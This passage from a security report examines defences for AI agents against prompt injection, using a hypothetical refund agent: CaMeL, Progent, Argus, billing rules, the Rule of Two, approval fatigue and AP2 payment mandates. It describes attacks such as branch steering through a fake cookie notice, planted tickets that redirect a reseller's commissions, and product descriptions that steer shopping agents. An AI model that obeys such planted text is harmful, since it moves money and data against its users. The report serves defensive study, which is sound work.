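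Better models should write better programs, so CaMeL should reduce task completion less when it uses them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the researchers' fix for messages between agents lowered the share for those two models by less than one further point.

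A better model recovers much less of the usefulness lost to CaMeL's policies. It can avoid some blocked calls by planning around the rules, but the policies still block any task that requires the agent to do what an untrusted text asks. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policies halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The figure of 13.4 points leaves the policies out, so it is probably too low for a company that handles payments.

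Some of FIDES's designers reply that such comparisons treat isolated agents unfairly. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that many real agents ask a person before every consequential action. Benchmark scores for undefended agents leave out those interruptions, but scores for isolated agents count a blocked call as a failure. The researchers instead measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent, running on o3-mini, could complete without human approval.

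| Agent | When it needs approval | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | For every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | When the label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | When the label check fails | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | When the label check fails | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES. It gives the model the applicable policies so the model can look for a plan that satisfies them, and it requires the model to justify opening a variable. It can also ask a person to endorse a text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

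The reply is convincing for a company that would otherwise have staff approve every credit. It is less convincing for a company that already lets its agent issue credits unattended, which would see only the lost tasks. Endorsement is also risky for support tickets, because it makes every sentence in a ticket trusted. A person who endorses a ticket about a double charge also endorses any line about bank details that they may have missed.

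### When the next step depends on the ticket

The CaMeL program for ticket 4417 worked because the employee had already said what the ticket was about. If the employee had written only "Handle ticket 4417", the privileged model would have had to write a program without knowing whether the customer wanted a refund or a cancellation.

It can write a program with a branch for each possibility. The quarantined model assigns the ticket to one of a few categories, and the interpreter runs the matching branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) took this approach much further with agents that operate a computer screen, where almost every step depends on what appears next. Their programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, versus 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's AgentDojo programs. With frontier models, the isolated agents kept up to 57% of the performance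 of ordinary ones.

An attacker can't add a branch to such a program but can influence which existing branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's program included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site while still following its program.

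Support tickets are easier to handle than screens because they fall into fewer types, and the company can attach a check to each branch:

| Branch | What a false ticket achieves |
|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | Nothing, if the program takes the amount from billing records and finds no extra payment |
| Cancellation | Nothing, if the policy checks that the sender owns the subscription |
| Anything else | A member of staff reads the ticket |

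Much of the loss of usefulness comes from the last branch. Any request that the privileged model's plan does not cover, such as sending a copy of the confirmation to an accountant, goes to a person, although an ordinary agent would probably have handled it.

If the company also wants tickets to initiate bank detail changes, the program needs a branch that calls the tool for making them, and a false ticket can trigger that branch. The tags will correctly show that the new account number came from an outsider, but they will show the same thing when the reseller really has changed banks. The policy on that call therefore has to require separate confirmation from the reseller.

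## Permissions, transaction rules and human approval

A reseller's confirmation is one of several limits that a company can enforce outside the model. These limits hold even when planted text controls the agent completely, because a ticket can't alter the software that enforces them. But that software can't judge whether an unusual request is reasonable, so the company has to decide in advance which legitimate requests it is willing to delay or refuse.

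### Whose credentials the agent uses

The refund agent has a billing key that works for every customer. The company could instead run the agent with the permissions of the employee who starts it, or give it a token (a temporary credential) that works only for the customer who sent the ticket. The table covers the case where an attacker's ticket fully controls the agent.

| What the hijacked agent tries | Shared service account | Employee's own permissions | Token for one customer's ticket |
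|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the attacker's own invoice | Any amount | Up to the employee's limit | Any amount, unless the token includes a limit |
| Credit another customer | Works | Works if she could do it | Fails |
| Replace a reseller's bank details | Works | Works if she could do it | Fails |
| Copy other customers' records | All of them | All that she can open | None |
| Continue after the ticket is closed | Works | Works until her session ends | Fails if the token has expired |

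Limiting an agent to an employee's permissions may protect less than the table suggests. Support staff often need to open any customer's record, and an agent can copy in minutes what would take a person weeks. The protection also depends on who starts the agent. In the ServiceNow case, the agent acted on a planted ticket with an administrator's access because an administrator had asked it to sort the tickets. At night, the refund agent has no employee whose permissions it could use.

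The token suits the work best, but the harness has to establish which customer it is for. If the harness relies on an account number typed in the ticket, an attacker can type a reseller's number and get a token for the reseller's account. An email's sender address is also weak proof, because senders can forge it. A login to the customer website is much better. For emailed tickets, the company could send a link to the address it already has on file and issue the token only after the customer clicks it. Ordinary software should match each ticket to a customer, since a hijacked model could choose any customer.

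OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a way to delegate authority to an agent. When a person or system assigns a task, software creates a task token that records the permitted purpose and ties it to the requester and the running agent. The harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The credential stays out of the model's context, and the billing system checks it when the call arrives.

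Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that general standards, including OAuth token exchange, leave companies to decide for each deployment which service may accept a token and whether it can be reused. A proposed internet standard for agent authorisation is still an individual draft.

Even a narrow credential can allow too much, because it permits a kind of call regardless of the reason for it, and the company's consent may depend on that reason. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that renews an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. Likewise, an agent with permission to credit a customer can give her $400 when she is owed only $40.

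Credentials can also remain valid after the decision to grant them no longer applies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its partners in four other countries, describes an imaginary company whose agent sorts support tickets. The company checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so an intruder who compromises a scheduling component can reuse old approvals to reach customer accounts, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would prevent the reuse. Ending a task doesn't always end its access, because another service may already hold a valid token, so OpenAI advises companies to be able to stop the work and revoke the credential separately.

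### Rules on tool calls

A credential can limit which records an agent reaches, and a rule on tool calls can also limit the arguments. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a program between the agent and its tools that compares every call with a written policy. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and states conditions on its arguments. For a customer with two invoices, the refund agent's policy might include these rules, in slightly abbreviated notation:

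```
forbid change_bank_details when { true },
    fallback return "A ticket cannot change bank details."
forbid issue_credit when { 50 < amount },
    fallback request user inspection
allow issue_credit when { invoice in ["A-301", "A-302"] }
```

Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A $40 credit on invoice A-302 goes through. A $400 credit goes to a person for approval, and a credit on another customer's invoice fails because no rule allows it. If planted text makes the model request a change of bank details, the model gets an error message and can continue with the refund.

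Writing such rules for every task would take too long, so Progent normally has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted text. The model can then propose changes as the agent learns more. Since a planted instruction could influence those proposals, ordinary software checks each one. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

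$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, looks for any call that $P'$ would allow and $P$ would not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink automatically but can grow only with approval from the person or system the company has appointed.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

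| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no changes | 2.5% |
| Changes allowed, and every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The third row, meant to represent a careless user, still beats the second, probably because many of the changes tightened the policy. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

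*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because automatic updates depend on a model filtering malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver addresses much of the second criticism, since a fooled model can't add a permission unnoticed. But it doesn't protect against an approver who accepts everything, as in the third row.

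Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed human approval. The refund agent would probably need it far more often, because "Handle ticket 4417" doesn't mention a credit, so allowing one would expand the agent's permissions. The company would do better to write its refund rules by hand as fixed policies, which Progent also supports and which a model-written policy cannot override.

The conditions in the sample rules also refer only to the current call, so the agent could credit $50 to invoice A-302 ten times, or credit $50 to a customer who is owed nothing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

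### Rules in the operating system

Argus, a defence Kashyap and colleagues published in November 2026, enforces limits at a lower level. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or connect to another computer, so rewording an injection doesn't hide the resulting action. Argus can be added to an existing agent without changing the agent's code.

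It first records what the user typed and derives a list of files and network addresses that the task may involve. The kernel then pauses any attempt to send data, or to change files outside the working folder, until Argus has checked it:

1. Does the target match something that the user named?
2. Does it still match once shortcuts and relative file names are resolved?
3. If neither check settles the matter, does a separate language model judge the action consistent with the task, with at least 70% confidence?

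Argus also tracks secrets. Once a process has read a stored password, that process and any it starts can send data freely only to addresses the user named. Sending data to any other address requires approval from the model in the third step. If an action fails, Argus kills the process responsible and lets the agent continue its task.

The researchers tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

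| Model | Attack success without Argus | With Argus | False alarms on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

With Argus, an average of 74.1% of attacks failed, including those that the models refused unaided. Without it, about 45% failed. Argus did well against attacks that ran unusual commands. On three of the four models, it did poorly against attacks that used ordinary file reads, searches and web requests, only 20% to 47% of which failed.

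For the refund agent, Argus would mainly protect the computer that runs the harness. Issuing a proper credit and changing a reseller's bank details both use an encrypted connection to the same billing system, so they look the same at the level of network addresses. Kashyap and colleagues exclude harm done entirely through authorised operations, and a false refund falls into that category.

### Rules in the billing system

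OpenAI advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For a customer credit, the closest place is the billing system, which records what each customer has paid and receives every call, whichever agent or employee sends it.

Its most useful rule would match each refund to a payment. The system would accept an automatic credit only if

$$\text{credit} \le \text{paid} - \text{owed} - \text{already credited}.$$

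A customer who paid $40 twice for March has paid $80 and owed $40, so the most she can receive is $40. A request for $400 fails however persuasive the ticket is, and a second request for the same $40 fails because the first credit has reduced the amount she can receive to zero. The rule therefore covers what Progent's argument rules miss, but it also blocks legitimate credits that don't correspond to an overpayment, such as compensation for a week when the service was down.

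The company could allow small credits of that kind, but capping each credit isn't enough, because an attacker with 100 fake accounts could collect $50 on each. Adding a limit of $500 a day for the whole agent would reduce the possible loss from $5,000 to $500 a day. The attacker could then use up the limit every morning, and honest customers would have to wait for a person to approve their credits. That is still better than the larger loss, since staff would notice the queue.

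Changes to bank details need different rules. Suppose the billing system waits ten days before it uses a new account and keeps paying the old one in the meantime. In the earlier example, the agent changed a reseller's details on 12 June and the next commission run was on 1 July. The delay would end on 22 June, so the $30,000 would still go to the attacker. The delay helps only if somebody checks the change before it ends, so the system should notify the reseller at once. Changes to contact details need the same delay, or an attacker could redirect the notice first.

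The company can also require two people to approve a change, one to call the reseller and another to release the new details. The agent's own request should not count as one of the two approvals. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and having a human approve high-stakes actions as well. Several agents add less protection than several people if they run on the same model and read the same ticket, because one piece of planted text may fool them all.

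OpenAI suggests comparing agents by their "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. The refund agent could redirect every reseller's commissions with the original billing key, but under the rules above it could give away at most $500 a day.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can also limit which abilities an agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. The refund agent meets all three conditions, since it reads customer records and tickets and sends email. However, Willison's warning covers data theft and does not address false credits.

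Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers changes as well. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session. If it needs all three, it should act only with validation from a person or another reliable check. The refund agent has all three, since it reads tickets, uses the CRM and billing systems, and issues credits.

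The company could satisfy the rule by splitting the agent in two.

| | Reading agent | Paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The ticket and the sender's record | A short form and the customer's payments |
| Can change | Nothing | Credits on that customer's invoices |
| Properties | A and B | B and C |

The reading agent fills in a form with two fields, a category from a fixed list and an invoice number. Ordinary software rejects the form if the invoice doesn't belong to the sender. The paying agent then looks up the payments and issues any credit due. The harness sends a standard reply with the amount filled in. Neither agent writes the reply, because a reading agent that could send email would have property C too.

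The split depends on keeping the form this narrow. As with AgentSys, a free-text field could contain a planted instruction, and the paying agent would then have all three properties. With only two fields, the company may not need a second model, since ordinary code can find a duplicate payment. A model would be useful for harder cases, such as a customer who changed plans mid-month.

The Rule of Two promises less than Meta's diagram suggests. The diagram labels every combination of two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). But Meta says in its text that the rule addresses the most severe consequences of injection, that systems which follow it can still fail, and that it doesn't replace least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the permissions its current task needs.

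The rule also does little to distinguish agents by how much harm they could cause. An agent that can only return a duplicate $40 payment has all three properties, and so does one that can redirect $30,000 in commissions. Because the rule counts properties within a session, it can also miss a stored injection. An agent that makes payments and reads internal notes appears to have only B and C, even if an attacker planted one of the notes. Meta suggests filtering data by author, but that would fail if the CRM lists another agent as the planted note's author.

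One way Meta gives to satisfy the rule is to let an agent read untrusted text and private data but have a person confirm each action. The company Evoke Security (2025) objects that this "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. It also concedes that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background, as the refund agent does at night.

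### What people approve

People can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue." Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Users weren't necessarily being careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

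Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Once per session, it replaced a permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

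The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. A billing clerk may find a wrong refund easier to recognise than a dangerous command. Even so, a 13.6% catch rate is low enough to cast doubt on any design in which a person approves a long series of similar requests. Two reviewers who each independently caught bad requests at that rate would together catch only about 25%.

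Adding a person to the classifier would also have helped little in this study. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A person who can check information the classifier lacks, for example by calling a reseller, would help more.

People do seem to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. They may have rejected many plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they must at least have read them. A company can use its billing rules to keep approvals rare. Approving 2,000 credits a day at 30 seconds each would take staff almost 17 hours, and they would soon stop reading the requests. If the billing system handles the duplicate payments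 itself, staff may see only a few dozen unusual cases a day.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Allow the agent to use the billing system?" contains none of these. A useful request to approve a $400 credit would show:

- the customer's name and the amount
- the payments and earlier credits on the invoice
- the rule that stopped the agent from issuing the credit itself
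- the passage in the ticket that asks for the money, marked as the customer's words

The figures on the approval screen should come directly from the billing system, because a hijacked agent could write a false summary that misleads even a careful reviewer. For a change of bank details, the reviewer needs to see the old and new accounts, the date of the next payment and a telephone number that was on file before the ticket was opened.

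### Signed payment authorisations

A company can also require proof that a particular person approved a particular transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this for agents that shop on a customer's behalf. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) analyses version 0.2 of the protocol, which Google released in April 2026. This version relies on two signed records called mandates. The checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and the payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the user authorised the charge.

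If the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent chooses products and assembles a cart.
2. The merchant signs the final checkout.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the user the checkout and the payment. The user approves both, and software signs the two mandates with the user's key or the key of a trusted company that provides the agent.
4. The user's wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for that purchase.
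5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against what it signed, and the payment goes ahead.

If the user will be away, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These mandates identify the agent's key and set limits, such as permitted sellers and a maximum price. The agent later signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and wallet check that the purchase stays within the limits.

Both final mandates contain the same hash, a short string that is computed from the merchant's signed checkout and changes if anyone alters the checkout. A hijacked agent therefore can't raise the price after the user has approved it or use the payment for a different cart. But the signatures offer protection only after the cart exists. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2, points out that mandates don't protect the reasoning that produces them.

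In its security document for AP2, which Louck and colleagues quote, Google calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage. But Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present sets no limits, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. Louck and colleagues tested three attacks, all delivered through a merchant's product descriptions, on the small Gemini models that the sample agents use by default.

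| What the product description does | Success | Why valid signatures don't prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the agent look up another user's payment methods | 90% | The lookup happens before there is a cart to sign |
| Makes the agent build a cart that differs from what the user was shown | 56% | The signatures match the altered cart |
| Steers the agent to a more expensive product with a claim about stock or the product's history | 73.3% | The cart matches the merchant's listing |

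The third attack contains no command, so training a model to ignore planted instructions might not help. The attack worked on all seventeen Google models the researchers tried, but it succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one model from another company.

They also built a defence that ties each payment lookup to the current user, so the agent can't name anyone else, and compares every line of the cart with the listing the user saw. This blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. It can't block the third, because a customer might want the more expensive product, so the user must confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise. A user who states a budget at the start avoids the extra confirmation.

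Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed, so the findings are better evidence about the protocol and its sample code than about losses in real shops.

The software company could use the same idea to protect bank details by giving each reseller a signing key and having the billing system reject any new account number the reseller hasn't signed. The refund agent has no such key, so no ticket could make it produce a valid signature. Resellers would have to keep their keys safe, and the company would have to replace lost keys through a process that an attacker couldn't abuse by submitting another ticket.

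### What official guidance asks

The most detailed government advice comes from ASD's ACSC and its partners, whose guidance CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced on 1 May. The agencies ask organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. TinyFish quotes a passage advising organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

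ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, separating agents that read from agents that act, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing to logs. They want people to approve high-stakes actions. They also recommend a clear instruction hierarchy and filters for injected text, but alongside other defenses, since any one defense may fail.

The agencies refer companies to the "zero trust" guidance of NIST, the American standards institute, for general security design. Under zero trust, a system checks each request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. NIST has also started an initiative on standards for AI agents. For lists of threats, the agencies refer companies to OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP includes "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks in language-model applications and has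 published a separate top ten for agents.

Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out part of the refund agent's job. A company that followed it would remove the agent's tool for changing the account that receives a reseller's commissions and leave that change to staff, because the task is not low-risk. Returning a duplicate $40 payment under the billing system's rules is arguably low-risk, so the agent could keep that task.
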